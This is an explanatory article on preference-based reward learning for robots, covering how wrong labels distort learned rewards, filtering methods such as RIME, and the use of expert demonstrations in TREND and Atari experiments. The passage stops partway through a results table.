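# Can a few expert demonstrations stabilise reward learning from unreliable preferences?

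## How does a robot learn from comparisons, and where do demonstrations come in?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot, or any other program that acts, by asking which of two short pieces of its behaviour is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step the robot observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It picks actions using a rule called the policy, which is now almost always a neural network. Training changes the policy to maximise the total reward over an episode, usually counting later rewards slightly less than early ones.

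In the standard version, somebody has to write the reward as a formula. A video game comes with a score, but household tasks usually don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear what it should contain. Sometimes the robot also lacks the necessary sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites earlier projects that needed accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

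A reward formula can look sensible and still reward the wrong behaviour. When Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then trained it on 200 human answers about which of two clips looked better, and it learned to walk on both legs. Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither put into a formula nor perform themselves.

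People misjudge clips, as do the AI models that sometimes stand in for them, and a reward learned from their answers can reproduce their mistakes. To counter this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland, proposes filtering out bad answers and adding one to three recordings of an expert doing the task. Whether the recordings correct the reward or something else depends on where each kind of feedback enters the training.

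### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. In outline:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program cuts short clips, called segments, out of the stored behaviour and draws pairs of them. In TREND a segment is 50 time steps long.
3. An annotator marks one segment of each pair as better, or both as equally good. Pairs that the annotator cannot compare drop out.
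4. The program fits a reward model to the labels collected so far. This is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a score.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores, as though they were the true reward.
6. The improved policy produces new behaviour, from which the program draws new pairs.

The last step matters because a policy in training learns behaviours that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering labels throughout training kept the policy from exploiting these errors, since the annotator could see the resulting behaviour and mark it down.

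The annotators were contractors who watched clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest. An error the model learns from a few labels can therefore distort a very large number of scores.

Many experiments replace human annotators with a scripted annotator, a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. The learner receives only these preferences, not the reward. Scripted annotators are fast, and they let experimenters introduce errors at a chosen rate. Most of the evidence about wrong labels comes from experiments that do this.

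### From labels to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two segments and r̂(s, a) for the reward model's score of action a in state s. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

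The log-odds of preferring one segment over another equal the difference between their total rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare these rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the first segment a total reward of 3 and the second a total reward of 2. Then P = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because P depends only on the difference between them.

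Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + y_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. The label (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the annotator chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a label for the first segment gives a loss of −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. A label for the second gives −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 for the first label and 0.73 for the second. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has a larger effect than one that agrees with it, which helps when the label is right but makes the model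 worse when the label is a mistake.

The formula also models human error poorly. It gives annotators a substantial chance of picking the worse segment when the totals are close, but with totals of 30 and 20 it puts that chance at about 1 in 22,000. Real annotators make mistakes on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which changes the 0.73 above to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps the prediction at 0.95. Huang and colleagues use the formula without this adjustment and filter out wrong labels instead.

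A preference label covers a segment of 50 steps and doesn't show which of them earned the preference. A total reward of 3 could come from one decisive step or from 0.06 on every step, and the loss would be the same. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the scores that a standard reward model gave along segments of a box-closing task and found them almost flat, far from the true reward. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops changing the model as soon as the preferred segment's total is ahead. That is slightly too strong, since the slope of the loss is still 0.27 when the preferred segment leads by 1, but by a lead of 5 it is below 0.01, and further training does little to identify which steps mattered. So even with perfect labels, a reward model can rank segments correctly but give the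 policy poor guidance from one step to the next.

### PEBBLE, the base algorithm

Most of the robotics experiments on wrong labels start from PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 to learn more from each answer. It makes two main changes to the loop.

The first concerns the start of training. An untrained policy moves almost at random, so an annotator comparing two clips of it can tell the program almost nothing. PEBBLE therefore begins with an exploration phase that has no task reward. The robot instead receives an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, computed as the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. The annotator sees clips only after this phase, which lasts 10,000 time steps in the published experiments.

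The second change is the reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used methods that learn only from fresh experience, because the reward model keeps changing and old scores go out of date. These methods need a great deal of experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which also learns from old experience stored in a replay buffer. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action, and moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. PEBBLE rescores everything in the buffer each time the reward model changes, so that the critic does not learn from outdated scores. On a four-legged walking task, this rescoring improved performance markedly, and the exploration phase added a further gain.

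PEBBLE also trains three reward models side by side, each starting from different random weights. A label is likely to be informative when the models' predictions for a pair differ, so a common method is to send the annotator the pairs for which the predictions differ most. TREND uses this method.

On six simulated manipulation tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn from few answers, but the scripted annotator never made a mistake, so the result doesn't show how accurate those answers need to be.

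Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined expert demonstrations with comparisons on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In the later PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues rejected demonstrations as too hard to come by and used exploration instead to get past the flailing stage. TREND takes PEBBLE and replaces its exploration phase with demonstrations.

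### Meta-World and its success rate

The manipulation tasks come from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a free simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a single Sawyer robot arm at a table. TREND uses three of them, and rates pressing a button as easy, opening a drawer as moderate, and hammering a screw into a wall as hard. Objects change position between episodes, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one movement.

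Each of the robot's observations is a list of 39 numbers. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), 18 of them describe the present moment (the gripper's position, how far it is open, and the position and orientation of up to two objects), another 18 describe the previous moment in the same way, and the last three give the goal. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it. In *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), which uses the current version of the tasks, episodes last at most 500 steps and return a yes-or-no success flag along with the hand-written reward.

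The success flag exists because reward totals are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues count most tasks as solved when the relevant object is within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. The success rate is the share of test episodes that meet this condition. Papers apply the condition in different ways. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as a success only if the condition holds at the last step, so a robot that opens the drawer and then knocks it shut has failed.

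The hand-written reward still matters because the scripted annotator uses it to assign labels. McLean and colleagues found that an undocumented change had replaced Meta-World's original reward functions with new ones. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. When they trained one method, PaCo, on the same ten tasks under both versions, its success rate was 26% with the old rewards and 74% with the new. Comparing success rates across Meta-World papers is therefore unreliable unless the papers used the same version of the rewards, and comparisons within one paper deserve more trust.

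### What a demonstration adds

An expert demonstration is a recording of an expert carrying out the task successfully, with the state and action at every step. In simulation, the expert is often a program. For example, Gao and colleagues recorded their demonstrations from a policy trained with SAC.

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which treats it as a set of worked examples. For each recorded state s the policy π proposes an action, and training reduces the squared distance between that proposal and the action a that the expert took:

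$$L_{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

If the expert moved the gripper forward by 0.5, the policy proposes 0.3, and their other three numbers match, the loss at that step is 0.04. The formula does not include a reward.

A demonstration contains more information than a comparison. A full-length Meta-World episode records 500 states and a four-number action for each, whereas a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. The demonstration also shows which step each action belongs to, a detail that comparisons lack. But all of this information comes from one run through the task, with the drawer in one place. If the arm strays somewhere the expert never went, the recording has no example of how to get back. Gao and colleagues name this narrowness as one of the two main drawbacks of demonstrations.

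The other drawback of demonstrations is that somebody has to be able to do the task through the robot's body. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that this is hard for machines with many joints and a shape unlike ours. Comparisons need only a viewer. At three to five seconds each, one person could give 700 to 1,200 of them in an hour, about behaviour that ranges from hopeless to good. The viewer can also rank two failures, which is information that a recording of success doesn't provide.

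### Random flips and systematic noise

The harm from wrong labels depends on how the errors arise. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes scripted annotators, each with a single human failing. Two of them illustrate the relevant difference in how errors arise.

The "Mistake" annotator reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability ε, set at 10% in the benchmark. The flips are random, so an obvious pair is as likely to be mislabelled as a close one, and the errors don't favour any particular kind of behaviour. TREND's scripted annotator errs in the same way, with ε at 20%, 30% or 40%.

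The "Myopic" annotator gives more weight to the end of each segment, as a viewer with a short memory might. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it, so in a 50-step segment the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first step carries almost none. Suppose one segment shows an arm that opens the drawer early and then drifts away, and another shows an arm that only reaches the handle at the end. This annotator may well prefer the second, and if so, it will make the same choice every time it sees the pair. This kind of error is called systematic noise because it depends on what the segments show.

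Random label flips average out over enough answers. If an annotator with a 40% error rate judged the same pair 101 times, with independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In practice each pair usually gets a single label, but the reward model pools many similar pairs to much the same effect. This takes many labels, however, and PEBBLE was designed to need few. By the standard formula of information theory, a label with a 40% chance of reversal carries about 0.03 bits, so it takes about 34 of them to match one clean label. Repetition doesn't help with the myopic annotator, who makes the same error each time.

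Human and machine labelling errors are unlikely to be purely random. Huang and colleagues note that both people and vision-language models can give meaningless labels when two behaviours are similar, so errors cluster on particular pairs. Their scripted experiments instead test random errors, which are easier to learn from, though at rates far above the 10% that already hurt PEBBLE's performance in the B-Pref experiments.

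### Two things that "stabilise" can mean

A claim that demonstrations stabilise learning from bad labels could mean that they help the reward model give higher scores to better behaviour despite the errors. One could test this by comparing the model's scores with the true reward, or at least by counting how many of its training labels were correct, a measure Huang and colleagues report.

The claim could also be about the policy. In that case, the robot opens the drawer reliably, even though the reward model may be as poor as before. The success rate measures only how often the robot opens the drawer.

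The quality of a policy doesn't always match the quality of its reward. Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recorded data for training policies, because earlier work had shown that policies could reach high returns on it even with incorrect rewards. Good performance on D4RL is therefore not evidence of a good reward. Without safeguards, a bad reward can also degrade a good policy. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walkers with 30% of the labels wrong and saw performance drop sharply when the walkers switched from exploration to learned rewards. They attribute the drop to the critic, which had learned from a biased reward model and steered the policy away from what it could already do.

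The loss for TREND's reward models uses only preference labels. The demonstrations enter through the policy's loss, which is the usual SAC term plus the behaviour cloning term multiplied by 4. Even if the reward models returned pure noise, the behaviour cloning term would still push the policy towards the expert's actions, so some of the robot's success could come from imitation alone.

A policy that opens the drawer by staying close to an expert's recording may not have an accurate reward model behind it. That may not matter to someone who only wants the drawer open, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward model to train another policy, adapt to a new kitchen or check behaviour that no expert has recorded.

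## What do wrong labels do to the learned reward, and how much can filtering repair?

Enough labels will average out random flips, but not systematic errors. Filtering out suspicious labels is meant to reduce the number needed, but when the errors follow a pattern, the filter can remove correct labels instead. Random flips are simpler to analyse because a short calculation gives their exact effect.

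### How random flips shrink the signal

Let p be the probability that the annotator's true preference is for the first segment, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts it, and let ε be the noise rate. The annotator can end up reporting the first segment in two ways. Either they prefer it and report correctly, with probability (1 − ε)p, or they prefer the second and the answer flips, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

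$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives a more useful form:

$$P_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves every preference probability closer to 50% by the same factor. A pair with p = 0.73 drops to 0.59 at 30% noise and to 0.55 at 40%. If ε is below 50%, the better segment still wins most comparisons, so the ordering doesn't change.

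Wrong labels shrink the reward gaps between segments and distort their relative sizes. If one segment is certain to be better, it wins 60% of the labels at 40% noise, and a reward model that fits those labels directly learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. No pair can have a larger gap than that, however different the two segments are. A true gap of 3 becomes 0.37, and a true gap of 6 becomes 0.40. If A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, the labels imply a gap of 0.37 for each of those pairs but only 0.40 between A and C. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

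The number of noisy labels needed to match a set of clean ones depends on the pair. For a near-tie, a small change in the true gap moves the observed probability only (1 − 2ε) times as far as it would with clean labels, while the random scatter in the answers stays about the same. Each noisy label therefore gives (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the gap as a clean one, so 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many are needed. Pairs with a clearer winner need a larger increase, because clean answers to them have little scatter and flips add a lot.

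| Noise rate | Labels needed per clean label, near-tie | Labels needed per clean label, when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 6 | 29 |
| 40% | 25 | 127 |

These multipliers are a calculation from the formula above and don't come from any of the papers. They are best-case figures, since they assume a learner that knows the noise rate and makes perfect use of every label. (The earlier figure of 34 labels at 40% noise counts bits, which measure how well a label settles a question with one right answer. The table measures how well it pins down the size of a gap.)

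### Labels cannot show which way up the reward is

There is one question that no number of labels can settle. Take a reward r with noise rate ε, and compare it with the opposite reward, −r, with noise rate 1 − ε. Under −r the annotator truly prefers the first segment with probability 1 − p, so the formula gives

$$(1-\varepsilon) + \left(1-2(1-\varepsilon)\right)(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

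For every pair, a reward for opening drawers with an annotator who is wrong 30% of the time gives the same label probabilities as a reward for keeping drawers shut with an annotator who is wrong 70% of the time.

The usual way to resolve this ambiguity is to assume that annotators are right more often than they are wrong. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) analyse the same ambiguity for groups of annotators. They prove that, if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the labels determine the reward up to a constant and a sign. The constant is harmless, but a reward with the wrong sign trains a robot to do the opposite of the task. They suggest using "external anchors" to determine the sign, but leave this to future work.

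One demonstration known to be good is enough to check whether a reward model has learned the preferences in reverse. If the model gives a recording of a successful drawer opening a lower total reward than random flailing, its ordering is reversed. At noise rates up to 40%, though, the usual assumption that most labels are correct already gives the reward the right sign, so any benefit from demonstrations in TREND's experiments must have another source. The assumption is less safe for particular kinds of pair. An annotator who is wrong 20% of the time overall may still be wrong 90% of the time on one kind of pair, and the labels for those pairs then support the reversed ordering.

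### What flipped labels did to PEBBLE

Besides the "Mistake" and "Myopic" annotators, the B-Pref benchmark has two that avoid hard questions. The "Equal" annotator declares a tie when the total rewards of two segments differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length. The "Skip" annotator refuses to answer when neither segment earns enough reward. Cheng and colleagues report that the "Mistake" annotator did serious damage across the benchmark's tasks, even at a flip rate of 10%.

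Their own runs suggest that the damage from flipping 10% of labels depends on the task and the number of labels. On Meta-World's button-pressing task, unfiltered PEBBLE succeeded in at least 99.8% of tests with the perfect, Equal, Skip and Myopic annotators. With 10% of labels flipped at random and 10,000 labels in total, it succeeded in 93%. With 30% flipped, success fell to 22%, despite having 20,000 labels.

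Errors in the reward can also grow before they reach the policy, because the critic adds up predicted rewards, including their errors, over many future steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by δ per step on average, the critic's estimates can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each later step. They use γ = 0.99, which makes the worst case 100δ. Errors in random directions partly cancel, unlike errors that always favour the same behaviour.

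### RIME: filtering by loss

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. It relies on a common finding about neural networks, which is that they learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, then, a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it. Keeping the labels with low loss and distrusting the rest is known as small-loss selection. At each update of the reward model, RIME goes through these steps:

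1. It measures how far each label lies from the model's current prediction. For a label that picks a winner, this distance equals the cross-entropy loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice.
2. It keeps every label whose loss falls below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses every label whose loss exceeds an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, about 6.9. At that point the model gives the annotator's choice less than one chance in 1,000.
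4. It leaves out the labels in between. They stay in storage, and a later update may let them back in.
5. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, and records the largest loss among them for use in the next lower threshold.

The lower threshold follows from assuming that the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least e^−ρ and the wrong answer at most 1 − e^−ρ. A flipped label must therefore have a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have losses up to 0.1 and flipped ones start at about 2.35, so the two groups are easy to separate. If ρ is at least 0.69, the loss when the model gives both answers equal probability, the two ranges overlap and separation is no longer guaranteed, so the filter works well only once the reward model is already fairly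 good.

RIME doesn't know the true ρ, so it uses the largest loss among the labels it trusted last time. It also adds a margin for new behaviour, since a policy in training keeps producing segments that the reward model hasn't seen, and correct labels on those can have high losses too:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses and α is 0.5. The weight β starts at 3 and falls to 1, so the filter becomes stricter as training goes on.

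The other part of RIME addresses the start of training, when the reward model is least accurate and the filter is most likely to discard good labels. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the internal reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It then carries the policy, critic and reward model into the main phase together, whereas PEBBLE resets the critic. This warm start, as Cheng and colleagues call it, replaces random scores with ones that the policy and critic have already adapted to, though it gives the reward model no information about the task.

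RIME was tested on three manipulation and three locomotion tasks with a scripted annotator. The table gives its average results on four of these tasks. The locomotion scores run up to about 1,000.

| Task | Labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press (success rate) | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% (20,000 labels) |
| Hammer (success rate) | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 58.5% (80,000 labels) |
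| Two-legged walker (score) | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 (1,000 labels) |
| Four-legged walker (score) | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 (4,000 labels) |

With the number of labels fixed, RIME performs well at 20% noise and poorly at 30%. More labels recover much of the loss. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule for near-ties, 30% noise requires four times as many labels as 10% noise. Hammering is the only task where RIME got that many, and its success rate at 30% noise was then at least as high as at 10%. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the standard deviation between hammering runs was over 40 percentage points. Labelling on this scale would also be slow. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 67 to 111 hours to give 80,000 labels.

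On button pressing, the filter helped more than the warm start. At 30% noise, the warm start alone reached 26%, the filter alone reached 65%, and the two together reached 80%. On the two-legged walker, which had only 1,000 labels, each part helped little by itself. The method scored 431 with neither, 483 with the warm start, 457 with the filter, and 741 with both. When labels are scarce, a filter needs other help to get started. RIME gets this help from exploration, and demonstrations might also provide it.

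Much of RIME's advantage seems to come from dropping high-loss labels, and less from its thresholds. Cheng and colleagues also tried a cruder filter that drops a growing share of the labels, up to 30%, starting with those with the highest loss. With 30% of labels wrong, it reached 74% on button pressing and 38% on hammering, compared with 22% and 9% for unfiltered PEBBLE and 80% and 59% for RIME. The gaps between the two filters are smaller than the standard deviations between runs. The cruder filter had an advantage because its cap happened to match the true noise rate, which is unknown when the annotators are people.

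### Pooling the segments, or judging the annotators

Two later methods avoid judging each label separately. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, which breaks up the pairs and puts all the winning segments in one group and all the losing segments in another. SARA trains a network to summarise random subsets of each group, so that summaries of winners resemble each other and differ from summaries of losers. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of all the winners. A flipped label puts the worse segment of a pair among the winners and the better one among the losers, which has little effect on a summary of the whole group. However, SARA ignores which segment beat which, so it treats a mediocre segment that beat a very bad one like any other winner.

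Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on datasets of recorded behaviour, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs, and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. Unlike most papers in this area, theirs compares the learned rewards with the true ones. On one set of two-legged walking data, the correlation between a standard Bradley-Terry model's rewards and the true rewards fell from 0.50 with no added flips to 0.11 at 20% and −0.14 at 40%. SARA's correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.81 and then 0.51 at the same noise levels. SARA did less well elsewhere. Its correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.02 at 40% on a set of hopping data, and stayed close to zero on one of the two kitchen datasets.

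Most of this damage did not show in the policies' scores in the same walking experiment. Training on the true reward gave a score of 108. The policy trained on the standard model's rewards scored 110 with no added flips and 109 with 20%. With 40%, it still scored 94, even though the model's rewards correlated negatively with the true ones. The recordings come from the D4RL collection, on which policies can do well even with incorrect rewards.

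Hosseini and colleagues judge the annotators instead of the labels. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each annotator k a trust value α and multiplies the reward gap by it:

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_k\left[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}$$

R is a segment's total reward. The method follows an annotator's answers when α is positive, ignores them when α is near zero, and inverts them when α is negative. It learns these trust values and the reward together, even if no two annotators see the same pair.

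Inverting an annotator's labels is worthwhile because someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. At ε = 100%, the factor (1 − 2ε)² returns to 1. TriTrust-PBRL scored 533 after 500 comparisons on the two-legged walker with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one who systematically gave reversed answers. It scored 263 when a third random annotator replaced the one who gave reversed answers.

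The sign of the reward is still undetermined, and TriTrust-PBRL sets it by majority. It starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every annotator, so the first update follows whichever side has more annotators. In a synthetic test with 200 runs per setting, it found the right sign in every run with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, and the wrong sign in every run when those numbers were swapped. On a Meta-World task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one annotator in four reversed, it reached about 85% success, while RIME reached roughly half that and PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME was not designed for this setting, since it has no way to identify which annotator gave a label.

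Because TriTrust-PBRL gives each annotator a single trust value, it needs several annotators to compare, whereas many experiments, including TREND's, use one source of labels. A single value also can't represent an annotator who is right about most pairs but consistently wrong about one kind. Such an annotator gets high trust, so the method trusts their wrong labels too.

### When the errors follow a pattern

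Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to RIME when the errors depend on what the segments show. They took three locomotion tasks and three Meta-World tasks, made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong, and trained five times in each condition. Their scripted annotators made errors on different kinds of pair:

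- pairs of similar segments, by direct distance or by distance in a compressed encoding
- pairs with a large difference in movement, such as the force applied at the joints
- pairs that the current reward model considers close
- mixtures of these, for example pairs that are both similar and close

They also built an adversarial annotator that uses the true reward to place its errors where RIME is least likely to catch them.

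With 10% of labels wrong, the lowest noise rate, RIME scored lower under patterned errors than under random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons on the locomotion tasks and in all 15 on the manipulation tasks. At 20%, it scored lower in only 11 of 24 locomotion comparisons, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the noise rate.

On the hammering task, the better method depended on where the labelling errors fell. With 20% random errors, RIME earned an average return of 2,616 and unfiltered PEBBLE earned 1,608. When the same share of errors fell on similar segments, RIME earned 1,066 and PEBBLE earned 2,023. On a running task where 40% of labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated on pairs that were both similar and close, RIME scored almost exactly zero and PEBBLE scored 280.

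Li and colleagues write in their abstract that a method without filtering can outperform the noise-robust one in most settings. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they compared RIME with three unfiltered methods and it loses if any one of them beats it. They report that RIME was "not consistently the best" in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. A direct count from their published results, excluding random flips, puts PEBBLE ahead of RIME in 30 of 84 locomotion conditions, 18 of them on the running task, and in 9 of 48 manipulation conditions, 7 of them on hammering. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Li and colleagues also tried several settings for one of the mixtures and reported the ones they considered best for each task and noise rate, which probably makes that mixture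 look more harmful than a typical one. Overall, filtering often made results worse under patterned errors, and usually did on some tasks, but it still helped in most conditions. Under random flips, RIME beat PEBBLE in all 12 manipulation conditions.

Small-loss selection assumes that wrong labels have high losses early in training. This holds for random flips, because a network can fit them only by memorising them one at a time, which it does late. The assumption can fail when the errors follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern as readily as it learns the task.

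Suppose that one pair in ten misleads a myopic annotator, such as an early drawer opening against a late reach for the handle, and that the annotator gets nine out of ten of these pairs wrong. The overall noise rate is just 9%. A reward model that fits the labels will give the wrong answer on these pairs a probability of about 0.9, so a wrong label has a loss of 0.11 and a right one has a loss of 2.3. A small-loss filter then keeps the wrong labels and drops the right ones. The model then trains on only wrong labels for these pairs and becomes more confident in them. If its confidence passes 999 in 1,000, RIME starts reversing the few correct labels on these pairs, which PEBBLE would have kept in training.

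The filter also fails to catch errors on close pairs. If the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, every label has a loss of 0.69, so the filter can't use loss to tell right labels from wrong ones. TREND's filter, in which three reward models pick out low-loss labels for one another, also assumes that wrong labels have higher losses.

Some patterned errors do less harm than random ones. Mislabelling two nearly identical segments does little harm, because the true gap between them is small. Li and colleagues saw this when they used a small vision-language model as the annotator for balancing a pole on a cart. It mislabelled 46% of the pairs, but mostly those where the pole stood at similar angles, and the policy's final return was −201, compared with −2,237 under the same share of random flips. RIME also often performed better under errors linked to large differences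 in movement than under random flips. On button pressing with 40% of labels wrong, it scored 2,907 under these errors and 1,238 under random ones. The harm depends on whether the errors fall on pairs where a wrong answer changes what the robot learns, which the overall noise rate doesn't measure.

Knowing the pattern of errors makes it possible to repair some of the damage. On the two-legged walker with errors on similar segments, Li and colleagues discarded the most similar pairs, in proportion to the noise rate, and this beat plain RIME at every rate they tried. Discarding half the pairs, without using the noise rate, still helped at 30% and 40% noise. Both fixes use information about the annotator that the labels don't contain. A demonstration also adds information from outside the labels, but the study can't show whether that is enough against patterned errors, because Li and colleagues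 left out TREND, which had no public code.

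## By what routes can demonstrations influence what is learned?

Researchers have used the extra information in demonstrations to train the policy directly, to produce more labelled pairs for the reward model, to set a starting belief about the reward before any comparisons are made, and to decide which steps of a segment a label should affect most.

Training the policy on demonstrations doesn't change the reward model's loss, but it can affect the reward indirectly because the policy produces the clips that the annotator compares. The other uses of demonstrations change the reward directly. Most experiments on these uses tested whether demonstrations reduce the number of labels needed, not whether they compensate for wrong labels.

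### Recordings of a game tester

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to train the policy and, in some runs, to produce extra comparison pairs. They wanted to save human time, since comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour, and to avoid the uninformative clips that an untrained policy produces. PEBBLE later addressed the problem of uninformative clips with exploration.

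In these games the policy is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each of 18 possible moves, and the program nearly always makes the move with the highest estimate. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) adds a loss term that applies only to the expert's recordings. This term penalises the network unless its estimate for the expert's move exceeds every other estimate by at least 1. If the expert's move has an estimate of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the gap is 0.5 too small, so training widens it. This trains the policy to imitate the expert, as behaviour cloning does for a robot arm.

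The full procedure runs as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays each game for three to nine episodes.
2. The program pretrains the policy on the recordings, before there is a useful reward model.
3. This policy plays the game, and the program cuts 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
4. The annotator labels the pairs, and the reward model trains on the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
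5. The program pretrains the policy on the recordings again, this time with the reward model's scores for the recorded steps.
6. The policy plays for 50 million steps in 500 rounds. The annotator labels new pairs as training goes on, and the reward model keeps learning from them.

The recordings still influence learning after step 5, because they stay in the replay buffer permanently and the margin term stays in the loss until training ends. Huang and colleagues likewise use TREND's demonstrations for both pretraining and the later online training.

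The full schedule has 6,800 labels, and shorter ones have 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. In most runs, a scripted annotator labelled the clips by the game's score. The program blanked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't read it. Each setting had three runs.

### Automatic labels

Some runs also used the recordings to train the reward model. The program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the recordings, and labelled the expert's clip as preferred. This produced 1,000 extra labels without further annotation.

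These automatic labels rest on the assumption that the expert does better in every 1.7-second clip, which is often untrue by the game's score. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain none and the scripted annotator labels them as ties. The automatic label still marks the expert's clip as better. This is wrong by the score but probably useful, since it trains the reward model to rate the places an expert passes through above the places where a beginner gets stuck.

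The assumption is safest at the start, when the policy has only imitated the expert and is usually worse. Later the policy may overtake the expert, and labels based on the assumption would then be reversed. Ibarz and colleagues applied it only to the initial clips.

### What changed in the nine games

The table gives rounded scores with 6,800 labels, along with the expert's average and the score DQfD reached when trained on the game's true reward.

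| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Preferences, demonstrations and automatic labels | DQfD with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
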